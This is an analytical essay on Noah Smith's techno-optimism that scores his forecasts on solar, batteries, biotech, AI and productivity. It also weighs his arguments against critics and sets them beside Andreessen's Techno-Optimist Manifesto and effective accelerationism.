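# Noah Smith's techno-optimism, Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism

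## Noah Smith's newsletter and its bets on solar, batteries, biotech and AI

Techno-optimism is the belief that people still have much useful technology to discover, that it will make life better, or both. Noah Smith, an American economist, has argued for it since 2020 in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He shares the label with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023, and with the effective accelerationists, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. Smith named particular technologies and a particular decade, so his optimism is fairly easy to check.

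Smith studied physics, took a doctorate in economics at the University of Michigan and taught finance at Stony Brook University. He then wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion until late 2021, when he left to write the newsletter full time. In *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, he describes his politics as centre-left and the newsletter as explicitly techno-optimist. He means that innovation will matter more than most people realise and will be "usually, though not always" good for the human race.

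### The stagnation of the 2010s

Noah Smith's newsletter began as a reply to stagnationism, the view that people have already made the easy discoveries and that innovation is slowing or becoming much more expensive. Many economists and investors held some version of this view through the 2010s. The economist Tyler Cowen published *The Great Stagnation* in 2011, and the economist Robert Gordon published *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* in 2016. The investor Peter Thiel's slogan was that people had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, the length of a Twitter post. MIT Technology Review (2026) traces the quip to the 2011 manifesto of Thiel's venture fund and judges the decade that followed even more mundane, citing ride hailing, grocery delivery and photo sharing. Cowen guessed in 2011 that the stagnation would probably end within twenty years, and Smith's *Techno-optimism roundup*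 reported that both Cowen and Thiel had become more hopeful by late 2020.

The statistic at issue is total factor productivity, or TFP: the growth in output that more labour and more capital do not explain. Economists get it by subtraction. If capital earns a share α of national income, then

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital grows 3%, hours worked grow 1%, and α is one third. Capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3%. Economists treat this remainder as a rough measure of technological progress, but it also includes measurement error and, in a boom, the effect of running the same machines for longer.

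In *Techno-optimism for the 2020s*, the December 2020 essay that set out his case, Smith gave productivity figures that were less bleak than the mood at the time. On one measure, American total factor productivity (TFP) rose 3% in total between 2010 and 2017; on others, private-sector TFP grew about 1% a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 3% over seven years is only about 0.4% a year, and Smith did say that TFP is hard to measure. He thought the slowdown of the late 1970s and early 1980s had been worse, and he dated the low point of the recent one to the late 2000s. He could not say why the gloom peaked afterwards, but he listed inequality, social media and "jerky tech founders" among the possible causes.

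### Ore, energy and the 2020 list

Much of the essay is about where to look for progress. Smith argued that Americans had come to equate technology with "tech", meaning software firms and whatever venture capital funds, though that industry does only about a third of private research and development. He cited an estimate by the economists Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow that about three quarters of productivity growth comes from improvements to existing products and only a quarter from newcomers that displace them. He expected vaccines to reach people through the medical system, solar power through utilities and electric cars through large manufacturers, so someone who watched only the App Store would miss these advances.

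Smith answered the claim that ideas are getting harder to find by comparing science to mining veins of ore. Each vein gets harder to mine as it empties, so the stagnationists are right about any single field, but old veins can lead to new ones, as the structure of DNA and the transistor both did. The comparison explains how stagnation could end, but not how often new fields open up. Smith listed promising ones without giving a rate.

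Energy came top of the list. Smith argued that oil had stopped getting cheaper, nuclear fission had disappointed, and the end of cheap energy "was probably responsible" for the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. A year later, he added in *Techno-optimism for 2022* that moving matter takes energy, so when energy use stopped climbing in the early 1970s, inventors turned to digital goods, which do less for productivity. Solar panels and batteries could lift the constraint because factories make them. Minerals tend not to get much cheaper to dig up, but the cost of simple mass-produced goods often falls as output grows, a pattern engineers call a learning curve.

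A reader commenting on the 2022 edition accepted its forecasts but called its history bizarre because it left out hydraulic fracturing. Cheap shale gas had already cut coal's share of US electricity from about half in 2005 to under 40% within a decade, and had also lowered power prices. The criticism is fair. If energy had been getting cheaper in the United States since about 2008 while productivity growth stayed poor through the 2010s, cheap energy may do less for productivity than Smith supposes.

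Most of the rest of the 2020 list was biology. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, had just gone "from a speculative tool to a proven one", and Smith hoped for cancer vaccines next. He also named gene editing with CRISPR (a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point), meat grown from animal cells, and AI as an aid to drug discovery and other research. He expected rivalry with China to lead Congress to fund more science. He guessed that three technologies favoured by other optimists, self-driving cars, nuclear fusion and virtual reality, would not have a large impact before 2030.

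### Later editions and the "Electric Tech Stack"

The list became an annual feature, and its order changed. In December 2021, energy and biotech led, followed by nanotechnology and space. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, *Techno-optimism for 2023* moved AI to the top. *Techno-optimism for 2024* opened with household robots and AI-made pictures, and added GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic, diabetes medicines that turned out to cause large weight loss. Smith also looked back over the series in that piece and concluded that "very few of my hopes have been dashed". He disclosed that he had invested in several startups in the fields he was praising.

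Since then, Smith's writing on energy has become an argument about manufacturing. *Why every country needs to master the Electric Tech Stack* groups together batteries, electric motors and power electronics. Combustion engines used to have the advantage in power and portability, but lithium-ion batteries now store energy compactly and release it quickly, motors with rare-earth magnets turn it into strong torque, and power electronics control its flow precisely. Along with cheap chips, these are the key parts of a drone and, increasingly, of cars, robots and stoves. A firm that makes one such product can therefore move into the others and spread its costs over all of them, as the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi did when it began building cars. In January 2026, *America must embrace the Electric Age, or fall behind* warned that the United States was forfeiting this manufacturing base to China by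 treating it as climate policy.

Another commenter questioned how far the base is shared. The commenter noted that the biggest drones draw a few kilowatts, while a fast electric car can need close to a megawatt at 800 volts, and argued that designing for such loads is a different skill. Smith credits much of the idea to Sam D'Amico, the head of Impulse Labs, a battery-appliance company in which Smith holds a stake.

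### How the bets have turned out

Eli Dourado, one of the optimists Smith quoted in 2020, wrote that a laboratory breakthrough raises total factor productivity only after somebody builds a business, gets past the regulators and scales up production. His point helps in scoring Smith's bets, because some were on invention (that a technology would work) and others on adoption (that people would buy it, build it or permit it).

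Solar power already worked in 2020, so Smith was betting on its adoption, and he was right. Jenny Chase, an analyst at the energy research firm BloombergNEF, puts new solar construction at 655 gigawatts in 2025 and solar's share of world electricity at about 8.8% in *2026 thread of solar-and-storage opinions* (Chase, 2026). She prices panels at 11 to 12 US cents per watt, still near the record low of 9 cents in 2025. But she expects the world to build only 584 gigawatts in 2026, which would be the first annual decline. Markets such as Germany already have plenty of power at midday, when additional panels would produce most of theirs. Smith had warned in 2021 that solar's cost advantage would shrink as its share of the grid rose.

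His answer was storage. Battery packs cost $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). That is up 5% on the year but still 92% below the 2010 price after inflation. In 2021 Smith was already citing a 90% fall, so on these round numbers most of the decline came before he placed his bet, and prices have fallen by perhaps a fifth since. Packs cost $88 in China and $145 in North America, and the price of racks for grid storage rose 23%, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, blames trade disruption and soaring demand for storage, though rising demand is consistent with Smith's bet. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027, and Colthorpe (2026) reports its forecast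 for this year's installations in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*. Electric cars passed a quarter of world car sales in 2025.

Smith overreached on winter in the 2024 edition, when he credited batteries with steadying supply through night, rain "and even winter". Chase disagrees, because a battery that charges and discharges only a few times a year is extremely expensive per unit of energy delivered. Her own all-electric house in Switzerland has 13.2 kilowatts of panels and would have needed about 122 to get through December unaided. Smith's productivity argument also depends on cheap equipment leading to cheap energy, which has not yet happened for American households. The US Energy Information Administration's average residential price rose from about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to about 16.5 cents in 2024, slightly faster than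 inflation.

Biotech has mostly produced the expected inventions, and the obstacle has been political. Moderna and Merck reported in 2024 that adding their mRNA cancer vaccine to a standard immunotherapy cut melanoma patients' risk of recurrence or death by 49% in a trial of 157 people. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Smith had counted on Washington to pay for this kind of research, but rivalry with China did not prevent the cuts.

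CRISPR reached patients in December 2023, when American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease. Smith wrongly described it as re-engineering cells inside a living body. Doctors remove the patient's stem cells and return them after technicians edit them in a laboratory. Smith's clearest miss is cultivated meat, which has not freed the grazing land he hoped it would. The United States allowed the first sales of cell-grown chicken in June 2023, but producers have sold only tiny amounts, and seven states had passed permanent or temporary bans by the end of 2025.

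Smith was right that AI would advance but wrong about the form it would take. His 2020 essay treats AI mainly as a research tool, and the protein-structure work at Google DeepMind that he singled out won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He later called generative AI a surprise. Even in the 2024 edition he was more excited by image generators than by language models, because one projection had good training text running out in the 2020s and images lasting into the 2040s. Language models kept improving anyway. In *Roundup #91*, Smith (2026) reproduces measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, as evidence that AI progress has sped up since about the start of the year. Adoption is wide but so far shallow. In *Roundup #78*, Smith cites a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, in which around 70% of firms used AI but over 80% had seen no effect on employment or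 productivity.

Some of Smith's doubts have held up better than others. He was too gloomy about self-driving cars. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling driverless rides to the public in several US cities. His early doubts about fusion have held up better than his later optimism. By 2021 he was writing that the old joke about fusion always being thirty years away was "just about played out", and in the 2023 edition he celebrated a net energy gain at the US National Ignition Facility. The reaction released more energy than the laser light delivered to the target, but the lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released, and no fusion plant sells electricity. Virtual reality, which he also doubted, has stayed small, even though the Meta division that makes headsets lost more than $55 billion between 2021 and 2024.

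### US productivity

The largest bet was that productivity growth would pick up, and for two years it seemed to be failing. Smith opened the 2022 edition with falling output per hour and worried in the next that the post-pandemic burst had petered out. But in *Something feels weird about this economy*, Smith (2026) put growth in output per hour at 2.5–3% a year since late 2023, compared with 1–2% during Donald Trump's first term. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* recounts a continuing disagreement between Gordon and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on the same question. Brynjolfsson expects growth to average 1.8% a year through the 2020s, up from 1.1% in the 2010s, and Gordon does not. Growth since late 2023 has exceeded 1.8%, though the average also includes the poor years early in the decade.

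Brynjolfsson credits AI with much of the acceleration. He estimates that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025 and thinks firms have reached the rising part of a "J-curve", in which a new technology first lowers productivity while companies reorganise around it, then raises it. The economist Martha Gimbel is unconvinced. She points out that the data are noisy and subject to revision, and that if immigration policy removed less productive workers, average productivity would rise without anybody becoming more productive. Early in 2026, Smith thought nobody knew. By March he was leaning towards the economist Ernie Tedeschi's explanation, which attributes the boom more to the building of data centres than to the use of AI at work.

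The choice of productivity measure matters in Smith's dispute with the stagnationists. Output per hour can rise because each worker has more capital to work with, an effect that total factor productivity (TFP) excludes. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also adjusts for how intensively firms run their equipment, and on its estimates TFP had a moderate burst in 2023 and 2024 that faded in 2025. So the acceleration Smith predicted appears in output per hour, though it came through data centres instead of cheap energy, and is much harder to find in TFP, the statistic he started from. Professional forecasters have moved partly towards his view. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that their median ten-year forecast for productivity growth fell to 1.3% just after ChatGPT's release and had risen to 1.8% by early 2026.

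## Smith's argument that more technology is good for people

Faster productivity growth does not guarantee that people live better, and Smith argues for each separately. He made both arguments in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published on 21 October 2023, the same week he endorsed Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with much of the manifesto but wanted to explain what he himself meant by techno-optimism.

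### Four kinds of optimism

Smith divides techno-optimism into two beliefs. Positive techno-optimism is the belief that much useful technology remains to be found, and normative techno-optimism is the belief that this technology will make life better. The terms come from economics, where positive claims are about how things are and normative claims are about what is good. A person can hold one belief without the other. For instance, Smith expects huge advances in autonomous drones but thinks armies will be their main users. Wars between robots might kill fewer people than wars between soldiers, but he is not confident enough of that to call the drones an improvement.

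Either belief can also be passive or active. A passive optimist expects things to go well whatever people do, while an active optimist expects it only if people take the right steps. That makes four positions:

| | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Computer chips will keep improving, as they always have | Fusion power will arrive if governments pay for the research |
| **Normative** | The internet will weaken dictators, whatever they do about it | Factories will improve workers' lives if the law makes them safe |

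Some people mix the columns, for example by thinking that progress is inevitable but does good only under the right policies. Smith leans towards the active position in both rows, with a reservation about each. He thinks that discoveries have probably become more expensive to make, and that technology usually, but not always, improves life for most people.

### The argument from choice

Smith's case for normative optimism has three premises:

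1. Technology enlarges what humanity can collectively choose.
2. People should have as much choice as possible.
3. Over the long run, societies choose in ways that also give individuals more choice.

Smith uses "technology" to mean any technique or skill and, like economists, says that it expands the set of things a society can consume. He grants that phones and the internet have made it harder for one person to live off the grid. But he argues that humanity could still decide together to make that easy again, whereas nobody in 1960 could decide to have the internet. He links this to GDP, which roughly tracks people's choices because it adds up what they choose to pay for, though it leaves out things like leisure and inequality.

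An extra option does no harm to a person deciding alone, who can ignore it, but rivals may not be able to. If two countries both learn to build attack drones, each may have to build them because the other can, and both may end up poorer and less safe than if neither had known how. Humanity could in principle choose not to build the drones, but it has no government to make that decision. The premise is therefore more convincing within a country than between countries.

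Smith calls his belief that people should have as much choice as possible "just a moral intuition". He does not try to prove it, and he holds it even though people sometimes choose things that make them unhappy. Evidence that a technology causes unhappiness therefore does not refute his argument, but he seems to care about it. He writes that he would not return the world to 1800 or 1971, but when it comes to 2012, he tells readers to ask him in a few years. By 2026, he was writing in *The poverty of anti-tech thought* that smartphones and social media together had broken many things about society. Billions of people chose those products, so either Smith values something besides choice, or their separate choices led to an outcome that few of them wanted.

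Smith's argument depends mostly on his claim about what societies do in the long run. Societies often overrule individuals, as when they put people in jail, so giving society more options helps individuals only if society tends to use those options well. Smith believes it does, on average and eventually. He compares the idea to the work of Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who argued that liberal democracy had outlasted its rivals. He also points out that it took many years to pass the laws that made factory work tolerable and made meat, cars and air travel safe.

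Cars in Britain fit this account, and they show how many people can die during the delay. The economist John Q (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, writes that Britain scrapped its speed limit in 1931. In 1934, when barely a tenth of households owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. A 30 mph limit for built-up areas followed in 1935, this time with real enforcement, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. Safer cars, better roads, driver training and medical care helped over the following decades. Britain now has fewer than 2,000 road deaths a year, and the rate per kilometre travelled has fallen by around 99%.

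Smith names several cases that went badly, including the Soviet Union, which invented important technologies and reached space first but impoverished its people. It also collapsed, which fits a claim about the long run. But "eventually" has no deadline, so it is hard to say what would count against the claim. Smith does not think that repressive societies inevitably fail.

China is his example of one that has not. He writes that Americans mostly use webcams for fun, while the Chinese state has built a network of cameras that its citizens cannot escape, and that minorities suffer most. He calls this a stern challenge to his optimism but supposes that life in China is still much better than it was during the Cultural Revolution. That comparison does not help him much, because China has changed in many ways since the 1970s. The relevant comparison is between how free Chinese people are with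 the cameras and how free they would be without them. Surveillance may also make his long-run claim less likely to hold, because people correct their society's bad choices by protesting, organising and voting, and a state that can watch everybody can stop them early.

Animals pose a different problem because they have no say in what societies choose. Smith admits that the growth of human population and production has been destructive for most of them, though he sees rich countries starting to do better. So even if all three premises are true, they show only that technology is good for people.

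Smith argues that someone who builds image-recognition software gives society the power to improve image search or to watch everyone, and society decides which to do. In his view, scientists who refuse to build something, whether nuclear weapons or AI, are betting that they would choose better than society would, so "innovation requires faith in society". His worries about AI have since strained that faith. His argument also has a problem in China, where an engineer who declines to work on surveillance has good reason to doubt that society will make the choice.

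### The argument from underfunded research

Smith's argument for positive optimism starts from the idea that invention has a positive externality, meaning that it benefits people who did not pay for it. Inventors may earn a promotion or even a fortune, but most of the benefit goes to firms that copy them, researchers who build on their work and the public. Too few people therefore go into research. Governments try to correct this with patents, research funding and tax credits, but Smith thinks these measures are "still wildly insufficient". He concludes that a lot remains to be discovered and that researchers would discover it sooner with more funding.

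Economists have good evidence that inventors capture little of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s. This externality shows that people search too little, but it does not show that much remains to be discovered. Even if scientists had already found nearly everything in some field, inventors would still capture only part of the value of the last few discoveries, and the field would still get too little money.

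Smith needs evidence that further research is still worth its cost, but he refers to "plausible models" without giving figures. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers made a simple estimate in 2020. If a country spends 2.7% of GDP on research each year, and each year's spending permanently raises income per person by 1.8%, then at a discount rate of 5% that gain is worth 1.8 ÷ 0.05 = 36% of a year's GDP. Dividing by 2.7 gives a return of about $13 for each dollar spent. They had attributed all of the growth to research, so they then allowed for delays and for the other investment that new ideas require. Even on cautious assumptions, they found it hard to get the return below $4.

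That is an average over all research, including the best of it, while Smith's claim is about the next dollar spent. A 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen comes closer to measuring that. They used changes in tax credits to estimate the return on additional research by American firms, and found it was about 55% for society and 21% for the firm doing the research. This supports Smith's claim about spending, but it is weaker evidence of how much is left to discover, because the figures come from past research.

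The strongest evidence against him is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors. They treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one contributes, and found that each researcher's contribution has been halving about every 13 years in the United States. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Returns on research can still be high, since a discovery can cost far more than it used to and still be worth much more than it costs.

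Smith accepts that ideas are getting more expensive but argues that society can afford them because it is getting richer. This is true for a while, but researchers' pay also rises as a country gets richer, so wealth alone does not make it easier to hire more of them. To keep growth steady on these estimates, the United States would have to double its number of researchers every 13 years. At that rate, if the workforce grew by 0.5% a year and research started at 3.5% of GDP, research would take up a quarter of GDP in about 40 years. Researchers in other countries and AI could take on some of the work. Smith claims only to be optimistic "in the short term at least".

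He also thinks that bad policy could waste the opportunity. He worried in 2023 that Congress was holding back science funding it had promised in the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support the semiconductor industry, and that Chinese theft of intellectual property was making innovation less rewarding. He disagrees with Andreessen about which institutions should advance technology. Andreessen lists government planning, monopoly and "sustainability" among technology's enemies.

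### Karpf and the robotaxi

Dave Karpf, a political scientist who writes about the tech industry, replied to the essay within about a week. He is not a techno-optimist, but he agreed with both of Smith's active positions, that plenty of technology remains to be found if governments fund science and that technology can improve the world under the right policies. He argued that a pessimist could say the same things in a gloomier tone by stressing that science funding has been falling or that tech elites are guarding their gains. Karpf thinks it matters much more whether someone is pragmatic or ideological about technology, and he considers Smith a fellow pragmatist.

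Karpf's test was an accident in October 2023, when a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. Karpf expected Andreessen to blame the regulators most, since the manifesto describes deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder", but guessed that Smith would want to punish a company that lied, because distrust slows adoption.

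Later events favour the pragmatists. After California stopped Cruise, the company admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its California permits and expanded, so the state's action against Cruise did not stop the technology.

Smith's essay offers an answer to the charge that his optimism is only a matter of tone. A pragmatist can doubt that much technology remains to be discovered, and one who does will want to spend less on research than Smith does. Smith and the pragmatist differ less on whether technology does good. If good results depend on good policy, an optimist must also expect societies to adopt good policy. Smith assumes they will in the long run, and without that assumption he would be the pragmatist that Karpf describes.

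### Who steers technology

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson doubt that "society" chooses how technology develops. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that powerful people do, and that in recent decades tech founders and investors have favoured machines that replace workers over machines that make workers more useful. They want unions, and democratic politics generally, to push inventors towards the second kind.

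In *Book review*, Smith agreed that technology's effects depend on how people use it, which he thought was obvious, but he rejected the book's plan for steering it. He found no example in the book of a government or union getting a company to choose a different technology to benefit workers. He also doubted that anybody can tell in advance which inventions will help workers. Experts had expected AI to replace radiologists, but demand for radiologists then boomed. Acemoglu had found in earlier work that industrial robots reduced jobs and wages, but Smith listed six later studies in which automation mostly went along with higher employment. Most of those studies looked at the firms that automated, so they cannot settle whether automation raises employment overall. A firm with robots may hire more people because it is taking customers from rivals, which then cut jobs.

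Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against his critics but calls his proposals for steering technology "all too vague". Still, governments have steered technology before. Germany paid generously for solar power, one of Smith's favourite technologies, when panels were expensive, and the mass production that followed helped make them cheap. But governments knew beforehand that solar panels would emit less carbon than coal. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that it is much harder to judge whether a new piece of software will raise or lower wages.

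Smith would rather let companies invent what they like and share the gains afterwards, through stronger wage bargaining and wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024), in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*, replied that this may be too late, because people who get rich from a technology also gain political influence, which they can use to block the sharing. As evidence that money buys influence, he cites research by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu on free economics seminars that right-wing foundations funded for American judges at resorts. The seminars changed the decisions of the judges who attended for years, and also those of colleagues who had not attended. Farrell connects such efforts to Amazon's claim in 2024 that the federal agency protecting union rights was unconstitutional.

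Smith missed the original post and answered it in 2026. He objects to using the word "power" for persuasion. Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so anyone who persuades someone has power by definition, and the theory can never be wrong. That is a good objection to their definition but not to Farrell's version, which predicts that people with money and connections will persuade more often than others. The study of judges tested a prediction of that kind. Smith accepts that rich people can buy attention, and he worries that they could use that attention to get richer and then buy more of it.

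But he thinks bought attention explains little about the rise of Big Tech. He says Americans tolerated the fortunes of Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos because they liked the iPhone and Amazon, and that "the iPhone was the only argument Steve Jobs really needed". He is probably right about customers, but Farrell's main example is Amazon's delivery drivers, whose routes and jobs depend on software that tracks them constantly. The fact that shoppers like fast delivery doesn't mean the drivers have agreed to work this way. Sales figures also show only which of the available products people prefer, while Acemoglu and Johnson are asking about products that nobody built.

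Smith concedes the point about surveillance ("he's got me here"). He had written about Chinese cameras but had never thought systematically about surveillance, partly because restoring privacy "seems like a hopeless task" when nearly everybody carries a phone and accepts the tracking. He points out that *Power and Progress* itself spends only three pages on digital surveillance, all of it about monitoring workers. But the concession weakens his 2023 argument that humanity could always decide together to make it easy to live off the grid again. If restoring privacy is hopeless, technology has removed a choice that people used to have, and nobody decided collectively to give it up.

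Smith and Farrell also disagree about whether the public can still push back. Smith sees a popular backlash building against AI and its data centres, which he thinks no amount of tech money will stop, and he expects the government to end up "quasi-nationalizing the big AI companies in some way". If he is right, the industry's wealth has not given it the lasting control that Farrell fears. Farrell could reply that British pedestrians got their speed limit only after organising against the motorists, which is the sort of organising that he and *Power and Progress* call for.

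## Andreessen's manifesto, effective accelerationism and the role of government

Marc Andreessen would let markets steer technology. He helped write Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular in the early 1990s, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, sets out his views in a long series of one-line declarations. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" and called the text a creed for a "Religion of Progress". That description fits the manifesto's tone, but Andreessen also makes an economic argument, parts of which are good.

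### The manifesto's argument

Andreessen names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population, and natural resources have physical and political limits, so he concludes that technology is "the only perpetual source of growth". He leaves out investment in machines and buildings, but the conclusion also holds in standard growth theory, which includes it. If capital earns a third of national income, doubling capital per worker raises output per worker by only about 26%, while the cost of replacing worn-out capital doubles. If a country keeps adding capital, replacement eventually uses up all its savings, and output per person stops growing unless technology improves.

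Andreessen relies on markets because nobody knows in advance which technologies will be worth having. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among millions of people, so a central planner can never collect it. Prices convey much of this knowledge. Entrepreneurs can see from a high price that people want more of something, and their competition to supply it brings the price down. A firm whose customers leave has to learn or close. Andreessen calls this process a "discovery machine".

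Andreessen wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop, in which clever people and machines find cheaper ways to produce energy, and cheap energy runs more machines. He measures success by falling prices, since a price cut helps a buyer in the same way as a raise. A household that spends 10% of its income on electricity gains about as much if the price halves as it would from a 5% raise. He hopes that physical goods will eventually become as cheap as pencils and that the world will support 50 billion people or more.

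Falling prices are a less reliable measure of technological progress in services. A nursery teacher cannot look after many more children than one could in 1960, but her pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen. Childcare therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods even when technology is advancing.

The energy target is also hard to take literally. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. Americans use roughly 10 kilowatts each, so 8 billion people using a thousand times that would need about 80,000 terawatts, or two thirds as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun. If nuclear reactors on Earth supplied it, their heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. He does expect people to settle other planets, and he may mean the figure only as a direction.

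Andreessen then lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include statism, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, cartels, "sustainability", "tech ethics", "existential risk" and degrowth, the proposal that rich countries should shrink their economies to protect the environment. He attacks universities as an "ivory tower" whose experts face no consequences for their mistakes. He is especially hostile to the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be held back until there is good evidence that it is safe. He writes that its inventors meant it to stop nuclear power, though historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution in the 1970s.

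The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" in place of footnotes. The first two names are pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. The list also includes Adam Smith, Hayek and Nick Land, the British philosopher whose term "techno-capital machine" Andreessen uses for the combination of technology and markets.

### Effective accelerationism

The two accounts belong to founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, which also quotes the baffled replies. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. Verdon had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding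 Extropic, which designs computing hardware for generative AI, according to Fridman in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

The theory behind the movement comes from Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a result in physics about how hard it is to undo a process. In a simplified form,

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(ΔS/k)

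where ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is a constant. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for doing work. Because the relation is exponential, a process that produces even a little more entropy is much harder to reverse. The physicist Jeremy England used this to suggest how life might begin. Matter with a steady supply of energy from outside may tend to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat, since those changes rarely undo themselves.

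Jezos and bayeslord go much further, concluding that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. They see evolution as one example of this tendency and intelligence as a faster one. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Crediting Land with the idea, they argue that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the meta-organisms most useful to civilisation. The aim of e/acc is to follow the "will of the universe" and speed this process up.

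The physics does not support this conclusion. The formula compares a process with its own reverse, so it cannot show which of two different futures is more likely. A physical tendency toward a result also would not show that the result was good. A wildfire turns the energy stored in a forest into heat much faster than the living forest does, but that is not a reason to start one. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

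The political argument is better than the thermodynamic one and doesn't depend on it. Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that don't grow and half of firms that grow by 10% a year. Average growth starts at 5% and rises by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, because the faster firms become a larger share of the total. If every firm grew by 5%, the average would stay at 5%. So a regulator who makes everybody do things the same way may also stop anybody from finding a better way. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, get distorted information from below, and do damage everywhere when the people at the top are corrupt.

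That is a strong case for letting people experiment, but "fitness" in Fisher's theorem only means growth. A firm can outgrow its rivals by making a better product or by dumping its waste in a river, and the theorem applies equally to both. Governments regulate partly to make dumping unprofitable.

Verdon's movement also differs from Andreessen on who progress is for. Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and Jezos counts himself among the "post-humanists", who expect intelligence to move into machines to spread to the stars. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes him promising a "conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Smith is closer to Andreessen. He supports technology because he thinks human beings should get what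 they want, although he also hopes our descendants, "in whatever form they come", will own the stars.

Andreessen and Garry Tan, another prominent investor, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles in 2023, and after the 2024 election several people in the industry connected Donald Trump's victory with the movement. By 2026 few people on X seemed to be using the label. It may have faded partly because its supporters got much of what they wanted from Washington, and partly because excitement about AI had become common. The movement's leaders have continued to promote it. On 1 January 2026 a16z reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) podcast about the manifesto, and Hsu, in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, interviewed Verdon for a documentary called *Machine God*.

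In April, Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, for a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin had answered Andreessen's manifesto with a 10,000-word essay, which Fortune (2023) covered. He agrees that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the right technologies. He proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and keep power dispersed, such as vaccines and secure software.

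### Smith's four disagreements

Smith endorsed the manifesto within days as the sort of enthusiasm that could "shake us out of the doldrums of the gloomy 2010s". He agreed that degrowth belongs on its list of enemies, but thought Andreessen was wrong about the state, bureaucracy, monopolies and sustainability, all of which Smith considered necessary for faster progress.

Smith defends the state's role in technology by pointing to its record. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped create the internet. The Human Genome Project launched modern genetics, and governments worked with drug companies to produce the Covid vaccines. He could have added Mosaic, the web browser Andreessen helped write at a University of Illinois computing centre supported by the National Science Foundation. Smith accepts that none of this is Soviet-style central planning, but calls it "certainly statist".

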